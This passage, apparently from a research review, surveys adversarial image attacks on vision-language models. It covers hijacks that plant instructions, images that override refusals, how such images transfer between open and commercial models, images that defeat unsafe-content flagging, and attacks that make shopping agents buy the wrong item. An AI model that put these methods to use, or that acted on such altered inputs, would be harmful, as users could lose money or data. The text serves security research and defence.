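Even with a stronger attack and stricter scoring, the comparison would not have isolated the effect of cross-attention, because the models differ in other ways. Llama 3.2 Vision has a vision encoder with 850 million parameters, compared with about 300 million in LLaVA's. Its language model is smaller and newer than LLaVA's, and Meta trained it on about 6 billion pairs of images and text, thousands of times as many as LLaVA's developers used. The study shows that both models are vulnerable, but not which is more robust or why.

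### Image resolution, model size and the choice of encoder

The 2024 study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues is more informative because it usually changed one component at a time. The researchers used 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, two for captioning and four for question answering. The table shows scores before and after their strongest attack, at 8/255, for one dataset of each type.

| Vision encoder and image width | Language model | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQA v2 accuracy |
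|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 224 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 116.4 → 6.3 | 73.9% → 27.6% |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 119.0 → 12.5 | 70.0% → 26.7% |
| CLIP, 336 pixels | Vicuna 13B | 123.7 → 7.0 | 75.4% → 33.6% |
| SigLIP, 224 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 118.7 → 7.3 | 74.5% → 30.4% |
| SigLIP, 384 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 124.1 → 6.9 | 77.2% → 31.2% |
| DINOv2, 224 pixels | Vicuna 7B | 104.8 → 2.1 | 64.8% → 22.5% |

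SigLIP is an encoder trained on images and text, like CLIP. DINOv2 learned from images alone.

Image resolution made no consistent difference to how easy the models were to attack in these tests. With CLIP, larger images gave slightly higher scores under attack in five of the six collections. With SigLIP, they gave higher scores in three and lower scores in three. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies that larger images should be easier to attack because they have more pixel values. An image 336 pixels wide has 2.25 times as many as one 224 pixels wide. The search may have needed more steps to exploit the extra pixels.

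A larger language model did not reliably help either. Under attack, the 13-billion-parameter model beat the smaller one in three of the four question collections but did worse in the fourth and in both caption collections. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the image features before the language model receives them, so a better language model has little usable information about the image. The gains on questions may also come from better guessing, since many questions have a likely answer even without a picture.

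Adding a second encoder gave limited protection. The researchers built models that combine DINOv2 with CLIP or SigLIP, and altered only the copy of the image that went to DINOv2. The caption score still fell from 113.8 to 6.0 in the pair with CLIP, and from 125.9 to 25.2 in the pair with SigLIP. The language model had apparently learned to depend on both encoders and could not identify which one was reliable.

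These tests also show why weak attacks are a poor basis for ranking designs. After a single gradient step, the model with CLIP still scored 94.2 on captions, while a model with an encoder trained only to classify ImageNet photographs scored 69.1. Under the strongest attack, they scored 6.3 and 2.7, so most of CLIP's apparent advantage disappeared. The remaining scores in the table may also be too high, because *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that LLaVA with its original CLIP encoder almost completely fails at the same budget.

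### Which effects can be attributed to the design?

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, come closest to isolating the effect of how the vision encoder is connected to the language model. They ran the same attacks on OpenFlamingo, which uses cross-attention, and LLaVA-1.5, which uses a projector. Both models used CLIP ViT-L/14 as their vision encoder. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the average score on four captioning and question-answering datasets fell from 53.0 to 0.4 for OpenFlamingo and from 76.2 to 1.0 for LLaVA-1.5.

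Cross-attention therefore gave no useful protection at that budget. But the experiment doesn't show which connection is harder to attack, because both scores were close to zero and could hardly fall further. The models also had different language models and training data.

The same study gives much clearer evidence about the encoder. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced CLIP's weights with weights trained on adversarial images, both models kept far more of their performance under attack. The connection and the language model stayed the same, so the improvement must come from the encoder. This fits the results of Cui and colleagues, whose models failed in the same order as their encoders.

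The claims that a Q-Former, cross-attention or discrete tokens make a model more robust, and that LLaVA's projector makes it unusually weak, remain conjecture. Most of these comparisons also tested whether attacks caused wrong answers, and the connection between the encoder and the language model could matter more for an image hijack that has to work across many prompts. To test these claims, researchers would need to train several models with the same encoder, language model and data but different connections, then look for the smallest pixel changes that defeat each one.

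## Does an image optimised on one model work on another?

An image optimised on one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer, if it is meant to make the model describe something that isn't there. In 2026, such images transferred to most of the commercial models tested. Images meant to make a model follow a hidden instruction or ignore its safety training rarely transfer, and when they do, it has mostly been to close relatives of the model used to make them.

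### Different content or a hidden instruction

Bailey and colleagues distinguish between changing the data in an image and hiding instructions in it. An altered photograph of a dog might make a model describe a bus, or the model might still recognise the dog but end every answer with an advertisement for a gift shop. Two other groups had already made images of the first kind work on models whose weights they did not use, but Bailey and colleagues warned that those methods would not simply extend to hijacks, the images with hidden instructions.

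Images that override safety training belong in the same category as those that carry hidden instructions. The attacker leaves the user's request unchanged and wants to change how the model responds to it, so what the picture appears to show doesn't matter.

### Hijacks that failed on other models

Bailey and colleagues tested whether their simplest hijack, which makes the model output a fixed sentence, transfers between two models. The success rate was 0% both for images optimised on LLaVA-13B and tested on BLIP-2 and for images optimised on BLIP-2 and tested on LLaVA.

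They then optimised a single image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, so one image can exploit both models. On BLIP-2 it again scored 0%, although BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP both connect images to the language model through a Q-Former. It failed there even though the researchers had picked the run with the lowest loss on BLIP-2 from several runs.

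The exact-match requirement hides a small effect. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4 during the optimisation. If this is an average per token, the typical probability of each target token rose from about 0.7% to between 2% and 5%. Even at 5% per token, a 15-token sentence would appear less than once in 10¹⁹ attempts. Bailey and colleagues thought that optimising on more models at once might make the images transfer.

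Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a much larger scale in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, using images meant to override refusals. They studied more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built themselves. Most came from Prismatic, a family of models that share their code but differ in vision encoder, language model and training data. The family includes a reproduction of LLaVA-1.5.

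They first optimised images on each of 30 models separately. The encoders included CLIP, SigLIP and a combination of SigLIP and DINOv2, and the language models included Vicuna, LLaMA-2 with and without Meta's chat training, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. Every image worked on the model used to make it, and safety training did not noticeably slow the optimisation. None of the images worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model, whether the image started as a photograph or as noise.

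Next, they optimised images on three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, even for requests not used in the optimisation, but on no model outside the group. Finding an image for eight models took about as many steps as finding one for a single model. We would expect it to take more if the image has to exploit a weakness that all eight share.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the images fail to transfer because there are vastly more possible images than texts of the kind that had transferred between language models. One image could then work on eight models in eight unrelated ways. But this can't be the whole explanation, because someone attacking an image classifier has just as many possible images to choose from, and adversarial images often transfer between classifiers.

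The researchers do not rule out transfer. They say a different way of optimising the images might have changed the result, but they lacked the computing power to try more elaborate methods.

### Partial success on near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues did find some transfer between models that were almost the same. They had Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rate each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful, and useful to someone with harmful aims), then rescaled the ratings to run from 0% to 100%. A score of 50% therefore means an average rating of 3, not that half the attempts succeeded.

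Four of the models started from the same CLIP encoder, the same 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and the same random projector values. One was trained on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, and the other three on that data plus one or two further collections. An image optimised on the first model scored about 87.5% on that model, an average rating of 4.5. On the other three it scored between 40% and 60% (ratings of 2.6 to 3.4), compared with about 15% before the attack.

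Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. The researchers optimised an image on a model that had made one pass through its training data, and the image had less effect on each later version of that model. After three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% that the model scored without an attack.

In a third comparison, an image optimised on a one-stage model did not transfer at all to a two-stage model with identical starting parts. One-stage models, which include many Prismatic models, skip the first of LLaVA's two training stages, in which only the projector learns. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to giving the projector different starting values. They infer that how image features enter the language model is critical for transfer.

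Images optimised on eight of these closely related models together scored near the maximum on a ninth that had been left out, unless the ninth was the two-stage model. Hijacks can therefore transfer between models that are similar enough, though few attackers will have eight near-copies of the model they want to attack.

### Why Qi and colleagues found some transfer

Qi and colleagues reported more success in transferring attacks between models. They optimised images to make each of three models produce toxic text, then tried each one on the other two. The table gives the percentage of continuations that the classifier flagged for at least one kind of toxicity.

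| Model used to make the image | Tested on MiniGPT-4 | Tested on InstructBLIP | Tested on LLaVA with LLaMA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 67.2% | 57.5% | 17.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 52.4% | 61.3% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA with LLaMA-2 | 44.8% | 46.5% | 52.3% |

An image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's rate by 23.3 points, nearly as much as an image optimised on InstructBLIP itself. Both models use the language model Vicuna-13B and have similar image components. Images from these two models transferred much less well to LLaVA, raising its rate by 8.7 and 11.4 points, compared with 43.1 points for an image optimised on LLaVA.

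Qi and colleagues counted something different from Schaeffer and colleagues, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. Qi and colleagues used text openings that already invited toxicity, so an image only had to push the model further in that direction, and a single profanity could be enough to get the output flagged. Schaeffer and colleagues gave high ratings only to answers that would help someone do harm.

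The table is also slightly biased towards showing transfer. For each pair of models, Qi and colleagues made four images with different limits on the pixel changes and reported only the strongest result. They also used an ordinary picture as the baseline. An image with equally large but random changes might have raised toxicity a little too, since even a blank image can alter how some models respond.

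The way answers are scored can make an attack seem to transfer when it has not. Schaeffer and colleagues examined a 2024 study by Niu and others, which reported that images overriding refusals transferred to several models, including LLaVA. That study counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and did not report how often the models complied without an attack. Its success rate on LLaVA was about 25%, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues measured across their own models with no attack. When they gave LLaVA one of the study's example requests without an image, they got almost the same answer as the study had reported.

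### Why a hijack tends to stay with its model

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation that starts with two simple networks. The first turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x) and multiplies it by fixed weights w to get its output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second network stores the same information in different coordinates. Its internal vector is Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and its weights are Qᵀw. The two changes cancel out, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore changes both outputs by the same amount.

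Suppose an attacker adds a vector δ directly to each network's internal vector. The first network's output changes by w · δ, and the second's by w · (Qδ). If w is (1, 0), δ is (2, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, then Qδ is (0, 2). The first output rises by 2 and the second doesn't change.

A chance match becomes very unlikely as the number of dimensions grows. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the size of the effect on the second network is on average about √(2/(πH)) of that on the first, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one. For LLaVA's visual tokens, which are vectors of 5,120 numbers, that is about 1.1%. Real models are not random rotations of each other, so this figure is only an illustration.

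Gupta and colleagues argue that an image hijack resembles a change to the model's internal vectors. The language model receives visual tokens instead of pixels, and the coordinates of those tokens depend on how the developers trained that projector and language model. Text tokens, by contrast, come from outside the model and mean much the same to every model.

The researchers trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones used to make them, while changes to the internal vectors mostly failed to transfer. In language models, learned vectors placed in front of the text overrode refusals on the model used to make them but rarely had any effect on others, even when the vectors were the right length for those models.

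They also tried text attacks on 16 Prismatic models, the family on which image attacks had failed to transfer. Text strings optimised on two models transferred to others, though with success rates from 0% to 100%. The strings tended to work better when the language model was the same, and the vision components made little difference. Images could transfer too, but only between models whose visual tokens were closely aligned after the projector. This fits the partial transfer between near-identical models and the failure when the first stage of training differed.

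### How a shared encoder carries content across models

Changed content transfers more easily, even though it also reaches the language model through the projector. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) breaks the problem into two steps. An image made on a public encoder must first change the features in the other model's encoder. Those changed features must then get through the projector and the language model and alter the answer.

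The first step is certain to succeed against LLaVA, because a dog photo altered to produce the features of a bus in the public CLIP produces the same features in LLaVA's unmodified copy, provided the image size and preparation match. The second step is likely to succeed as well, because LLaVA's developers trained the projector and language model to turn bus features into the word "bus". Other developers trained their own models to do the same, so two models will both describe a bus even though their visual tokens for it may look quite different.

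No such training makes two models respond alike to the unusual features that cause one of them to produce a gift-shop advertisement. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, all the models compute a description of a bus, but the advertisement depends on one model's internal coordinates. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the two sets of results, but none of these studies tested both kinds of image on the same models with the same method.

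Transfer becomes harder when the encoders differ. Zhang and colleagues identified the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model, then divided the number of patches in both models' sets by the number in either set. The result was 0.156 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and SigLIP, and 0.112 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Random selection would give about 0.111, so by this measure even the patches important to LLaVA and to the type of encoder it contains overlapped barely more than chance. An attack optimised on one model can therefore change many features that another model barely uses.

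Still, encoders trained on images and captions have to represent many of the same things, such as dogs, buses and market stalls. If an attacker alters an image so that several public encoders represent it as showing something else, an encoder the attacker has never seen may do so too.

### Closed models in 2026

Two studies from autumn 2026 found that content-changing images transfer to commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made images using only public CLIP encoders and tested them on ten commercial models. On average, 77.1% of the images made the model describe the scene the researchers had chosen. The next table gives the success rates for six models at three perturbation budgets.

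| Model | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 64% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 40% | 63% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53% | 67% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 72% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 59% | 71% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25% | 67% | 79.7% |
| Average | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 have open weights, but the researchers did not use them to make the images. With a budget of 8/255, the average is little more than half the average at 16/255, but a careful viewer may be able to see the changes at the larger budget.

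Nie and colleagues judged whether an attack had succeeded by having the model describe both the altered image and the picture it was supposed to resemble. A language model scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they counted any score above 0.5 as a success. The attack also reduced average accuracy on questions about the original picture from 60.7% to 16.1% across six models.

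Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 described the false scene in 64% of cases without reasoning and in 70% with high reasoning. This may be because extra reasoning can't recover what the image showed if the features already represent something else.

An altered image can get past a safety check by making the model see false content, without overriding any refusals. When Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to flag unsafe pictures, it caught 76.3% of the originals and 9.1% of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.8's detection rate fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. Both models may have applied their rules correctly to what they appeared to see.

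Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested 100 pairs of images at a budget of 16/255. They made the images without querying the commercial models, and the attack succeeded on 93% of the pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini-3.5-Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also succeeded on 81% with the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, so this older open model was no easier to fool than Gemini.

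The threshold for similarity was only 0.3, and many of the successes were partial. Each target scene had three keywords. GPT-5's description matched at least one of them in 88% of cases, but all three in only 19%. Claude's figures were 73% and 10%. However, the threshold does not seem to have let unrelated descriptions through, because several older attacks scored under 5% by the same measure, and people who checked 300 of the judgements agreed with 93.7% of them.

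Results on the same model family can vary widely between laboratories. For comparison, both studies ran the same two earlier attacks at the same budget. Nie and colleagues measured success rates of 42.8% and 50.2% on Claude 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 9% and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite their looser threshold. The choice of public encoders, the images or the exact version of Claude could explain the difference, so a low success rate for one attack is weak evidence that a model is robust.

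Neither study tried to plant an instruction or to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse, so their high success rates are little evidence about whether hijacks transfer to closed models. The failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for open models also provide little evidence about whether a closed model can be trusted to describe a picture correctly.

### If someone fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private

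Many companies train an open vision-language model further on their own data and do not publish the new weights, but an attacker can still download the original model.

Keeping a model's weights private does little to protect against images that make it describe false content if its vision encoder is public. Retraining the encoder might help, but the 2026 results suggest that these images often work even when the attacker knows nothing about the encoder. A company that relies on such a model to read documents or to screen pictures should assume that outsiders can make images that fool it.

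The evidence on hijacks is less clear. Experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image made on the original model becomes less effective as that model is trained further. In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. Images made in the ordinary way on the public model rarely overrode the refusals of fine-tuned versions.

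But when the researchers adapted their attack to allow for fine-tuning, it succeeded more than 86.5% of the time without access to the fine-tuned models. It worked even on versions that had received extra safety training. The failure of ordinary adversarial images therefore doesn't show that a private version is safe.

The 86.5% figure probably overstates what an image alone can do. The attack also altered the wording of the request, and Wang and colleagues set no limit on the changes to the pixels. They counted an answer as a success if it contained a set phrase of agreement and no refusal phrases, so some successes may have given no real help. They also tested only one family of models, so the figure may not apply to a fine-tuned LLaVA.

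A company in this position has an advantage over outsiders because it holds both sets of weights. It can optimise images on the public model and try them on its own version, and it can attack its own version directly to see how it would fare if the weights leaked. It should also test text attacks, since Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that these carry over more easily between models with the same language model.

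## Do newer open models and the agents built on them have the same weakness?

Small, deliberate pixel changes still fool newer open vision-language models. The best white-box evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. In a September 2026 test, changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value made Qwen3-VL report one object in place of another in about 64% of cases. Qwen2.5-VL seemed much more robust than LLaVA in an earlier test, but probably in large part because the attacks were weak. When such a model controls a browser, misreading an image can lead it to buy the wrong product, though the evidence so far comes from simulated shops and websites.

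### How current models take in images

Most open models still follow LLaVA's pattern, in which a vision encoder feeds a small trained connector that puts visual tokens in the prompt. But developers have mostly replaced LLaVA's encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, and some now train the new encoder together with the language model.

| Model | Vision encoder | Connection | Encoder trained further? | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
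| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Two-layer projector | No | Public |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | Qwen's own | Small projector | Yes | Public |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | SigLIP 2 | Two-layer projector, plus extra features in early layers | Yes | Public |
| Gemma 4, most sizes (2026) | Google's own, 150 or 550 million parameters | Up to 1,120 visual tokens | No, frozen in pre-training | Public |
| Gemma 4 12B (2026) | None | One matrix applied to the pixels | Not applicable | Public |

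Some newer LLaVA models use neither CLIP nor LLaMA-2. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) keeps the three-part design but uses the RICE-ViT encoder and the language model Qwen3. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) changes the encoder again and connects it to Qwen3-8B with a two-layer projector. InternVL3 has its own encoder and also puts image tokens in the prompt, according to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025). Llama 3.2 Vision is the main exception among the older families because it uses cross-attention layers instead.

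The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes two additions to the pattern. The projector merges each 2-by-2 block of image features into one visual token. Three more projectors add features from the encoder's intermediate layers to the vectors in the language model's first three layers. An attacker can therefore compute gradients through all four routes from the image to the language model.

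Qwen's developers first trained only the projector, as LLaVA's did, but then trained every part of the model on about 2.1 trillion tokens of text and images. Because this changed the encoder, it no longer matches the public SigLIP 2. An attacker who wants the exact features needs Qwen3-VL's own files, which are also public.

Unlike LLaVA, Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the model cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, each with 6,912 values, and a single trained matrix turns each square into a vector for the language model. The language model then has to do the image processing that CLIP does in LLaVA. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) describes Gemma 4 12B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models without encoders to handle text, audio and images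 together.

An attacker can still compute gradients back to the pixels in this design, since the pixels now reach the language model through one matrix multiplication and a few simple steps. The design does rule out attacking the encoder alone, as Zini and colleagues did, which takes less compute than attacking the whole model. An attacker might save a similar amount of compute by running only the language model's early layers, if those have taken over the encoder's job, but this is a guess.

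Dropping the encoder also lowers accuracy, at least in small models. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compared two models with the same computing budget and a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. The one with an encoder averaged 44.4% on image questions, and the one without averaged 39.0%. On questions about scanned documents, they scored 35.6% and 18.0%. This may be one reason most developers still use encoders.

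Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights are public, keeps a vision encoder. The encoder has 401 million parameters in a model of 2.8 trillion, according to the model card, *Kimi K3*. The developers trained it from scratch by next-token prediction, according to *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the technical report. CLIP learned by matching images with captions, so the two encoders may well have different weaknesses.

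Outsiders can still connect an existing vision encoder to an existing language model, as LLaVA's developers did in 2023. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained a projector of 50 million parameters to connect the encoder of Kimi K2.6 to GLM 5.2 and 5.3, two large language models that had no image input. They did not change the weights of the encoder or the language models. A model built this way inherits the encoder's weaknesses.

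### LLaVA and Qwen as shopping agents

Paredes La Torre (2026), in *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in a staged online shop. An agent received a command such as "buy a sweater", took a screenshot of the shop and passed it to the model, which replied with the number of a product to click. A program then made the click. One product picture contained changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value.

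Two of the attacks used the tested model's own gradients. One was PGD, and the other was a variant that starts from the unaltered image instead of a random point near it. A third attack used only CLIP encoders and pushed the image's features away from their original values. Each figure below comes from 630 trials.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B, wrong purchases | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrong purchases |
|---|---|---|
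| None | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| PGD without a random start | 52.6% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 53.8% | 7.7% |
| CLIP encoders only | 66.9% | 15.5% |

Paredes La Torre concludes that Qwen2.5-VL is significantly more robust than LLaVA and suggests that its architecture may be the reason. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it remains after subtracting the errors each model makes without an attack. The CLIP attack added 57 percentage points of wrong purchases for LLaVA and 14 for Qwen.

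But the white-box attacks can't have been close to the best possible ones. Someone who has Qwen's weights can also run the CLIP attack and keep its result, so a white-box attack that does half as well as the CLIP attack has failed to find more effective images within the same budget. The same is true for LLaVA, where the gap between the attacks is smaller.

The way the images were made may explain some of this. The method optimises a picture together with a question about it and can stop once the model gives a confident wrong answer. But in the shop, the model saw that picture within a screenshot, at whatever size the browser displayed it, beside unaltered products. An agent looking for trousers can ignore a strange-looking sweatshirt if it still recognises the trousers. Qwen2.5-VL made fewer mistakes even without an attack, so it may have been better at reading the rest of the page.

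The CLIP attack also tested the two models differently. One of the four encoders it used was CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder inside LLaVA-1.5. This made it close to a white-box attack on LLaVA's encoder, while against Qwen it had to transfer to a different encoder. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that Qwen2.5-VL's encoder also began with CLIP-style training, but that its developers then trained it together with the rest of the model.

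Paredes La Torre defines success as buying the product that the attacker chose, but the published success rates equal the share of all purchases that were wrong. In one example, the user asks for trousers and LLaVA picks a golf bag, although the altered picture shows a sweatshirt. In another, the user asks for a sweater and the agent buys the sweatshirt with the altered picture, which could pass for a correct purchase except that it costs $7,400. The study is good evidence that image changes can disrupt a shopping agent, but weaker evidence that an attacker can choose what it buys.

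### A stronger attack on Qwen

Six months later, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL with a method that works on the visual tokens. They chose a second picture that the model should "see" and altered the first until each of its visual tokens pointed in nearly the same direction as the token at the same position in the second. If fᵢ(x) is the i-th of N visual tokens for image x, and x* is the second picture, they looked for the change δ that achieves

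maximise (1/N) Σᵢ cos( fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x*) ) over δ, with |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j

For Qwen3-VL they averaged this over all four routes by which the image enters the language model.

Matching position by position removes the old content as it adds the new, because a token that moves towards "cat" also moves away from "dog". Zhang and colleagues tested this on 469 pairs of photographs covering 102 kinds of object. They counted a full replacement only if the model named the new object, confirmed that it was there and denied that the old one was. They asked each question in a new conversation.

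| Largest change per pixel value | Qwen2.5-VL: new object confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: full replacement | Qwen3-VL: new object confirmed | Qwen3-VL: full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 79.5% | 33.0% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 96.4% | 66.1% | 98.3% | 64.4% |

For comparison, they used PGD to optimise images so that Qwen3-VL would name the new object in answer to one question. By the same criterion, this attack's success rate levelled off at about 24%, even at 16/255, where matching the tokens reached 72%. PGD did well on the question it had optimised for, but the model often went on to say that the old object was there too. An attack on the encoder's general features scored 0% at every budget, so testing with that method alone might have suggested that Qwen3-VL was immune.

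Zini and colleagues' encoder-only attack made the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL describe a chosen picture in 9.2% of cases, with a perturbation limit of about 13/255. Zhang and colleagues fully replaced the object in 66.1% of cases with a tighter limit of 8/255. The two studies used different image pairs and success criteria, and possibly different model sizes. But Zini and colleagues also took 50 gradient steps where Zhang and colleagues took 500, so much of the difference probably comes from the attack.

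These results do not show whether Qwen is easier or harder to attack than LLaVA. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on LLaVA-1.5, but it did not converge within 500 steps, so they reported no figures. That failure does not show that LLaVA-1.5 is robust, because other attacks succeed against it almost every time. Similarly, Qwen2.5-VL did well in the staged shop, but other attacks might still succeed against it.

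Some evidence suggests that Qwen is harder to attack with images made on other models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) took three earlier attacks, optimised on an older model called ALBEF, and asked newer models whether the altered images and texts still matched. The attacks succeeded 50% to 67% of the time on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and 90% to 91% on a LLaVA model built on Mistral. This difference could matter in practice, but it offers no protection from an attacker who downloads Qwen's weights.

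Video may be easier to attack than still images. By changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, a single unit, Zhang and colleagues got full replacement in 35.9% of 128 pairs of short clips on Qwen3-VL. Changes of the same size had almost no effect on photographs. However, the clips came from a different collection than the photographs, and the attacker had to know which frames the model would sample. A single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and the researchers did not check its judgements against human ones.

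### Disrupting an answer is easier than choosing it

Making a model give any wrong answer is much easier than making it give one the attacker chose. With image changes of about 13/255, the untargeted attack by Zini and colleagues on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded roughly ten times as often as their targeted one.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) found a larger gap between changing a model's answer and making it output a chosen phrase. They optimised images to make several open models output phrases such as "visit www.example.com", converted the results into faint noise with a separate CLIP-based network, and added the noise to ordinary photographs and screenshots. They limited the noise to 16/255. Of 6,615 answers, 66.4% differed noticeably from the answer to the unaltered image, but only 50 contained anything related to the chosen phrase, and only 2 contained the phrase or a close match.

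Both came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. In the example Liu and Lao describe, the picture was a screenshot of computer code and the user had asked for all its text. The model instead described a web browser and included the attacker's address in its answer. A false address would look natural in the answer to such a request.

These low rates don't show that newer models resist image hijacks. Bailey and colleagues, who optimised the final image directly, nearly always made LLaVA output their fixed sentence at half this budget. Liu and Lao passed their images through a network that was not trained to preserve particular words, and they think this step lost much of the signal. Their study is better evidence about one low-compute way of making many adversarial images than about what a patient attacker with the weights could do.

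*Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that direct optimisation can control each token of a model's output. The LLaVA hijack experiments, which used one image for many unseen prompts, have not been repeated on models such as Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 or Kimi K3. None of these white-box studies attacked a model without an encoder.

### When the model acts

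A chatbot's wrong description does harm only if somebody believes it, but an agent's software may carry out the model's output without anyone reading it. An agent that browses the web also processes images posted by strangers, including sellers, advertisers and other users.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a blue mug. A seller of white mugs uploads a photograph of one, altered so that vision encoders represent it as blue. The shop resizes the photograph and displays it among other products. The agent's browser takes a screenshot, the model picks the white mug, and the software clicks on it.

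The seller controls only the picture, not the user's request, the rest of the page or the model. The company that runs the agent decides what a click can lead to. If the agent may only add items to a basket, the user sees a white mug at the checkout and removes it. If the agent may also pay, it spends the user's money before anyone has looked at the picture, and the user discovers the mistake only when a white mug arrives in the post.

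This seller doesn't need an image hijack. The agent follows the user's request, but the picture gives it wrong information about the mug rather than a hidden instruction. Images of this kind often transfer between models, which makes the attack easier than it might seem. Partial success may also be enough if the agent's software only needs the model to answer "yes" when asked whether a product is a blue mug. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL confirmed the false object in 80.6% of cases at 4/255, more than twice as often as it passed all three checks.

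Other harms do require a hijack. To get an agent to send the user's messages to someone else, an image has to make it output a particular command, as in Bailey and colleagues' context-leak test. The agent must also have access to the messages and permission to send them. The same command would have no effect if the agent could only search a shop's catalogue.

Attackers also face obstacles on real websites. Shops compress and resize pictures, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether their images still work afterwards. A picture's position on the screen can also vary, and such variation greatly weakened the patch hijacks on LLaVA. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacked the price limits of shopping agents in 200 simulated scenarios, assumed that the attacker knew where the picture would appear. Making each image took about 45 seconds on one Nvidia A100. The attack was designed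 for CLIP, and in preliminary checks it transferred less well to SigLIP and InternVL's encoder, which are closer to what many current models use.

An agent may contain more than one model, and an attacker can target the weakest. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) studied web agents whose main model receives written captions of the pictures on a page. When a separate model wrote the captions and the attacker had its weights, attacks using altered pictures succeeded 31% of the time. These attacks could work even if the main model was closed, because it received the false caption as ordinary text. When the main model wrote its own captions, attacks using images optimised on CLIP succeeded 19% of the time.

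### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All these attacks on agents took place in staged or simulated environments. None of the studies documents an optimised image misleading an agent in ordinary use, and we can't tell from them how often anyone has tried.

Attackers may have little reason to alter images while text works at least as well. In the 2024 study of web agents, planted text succeeded 40% of the time against an agent based on GPT-4o, more than either image attack, and an attacker can write it without computing gradients. Altering pixels would be more useful to someone who can upload pictures but not text, or who expects a person or a filter to read the page.

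A real attack could also be hard to recognise. The altered picture looks normal, and the only visible result may be a wrong purchase, which an unreliable agent can also make on its own. In Paredes La Torre's shop, the LLaVA agent bought the wrong product about one time in ten without any attack. To tell an attack from an ordinary mistake, an investigator would need the exact image file that the agent received, and would have to run the model on both that file and a clean photograph of the same product.

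## What defends an open vision-language model, and how well?

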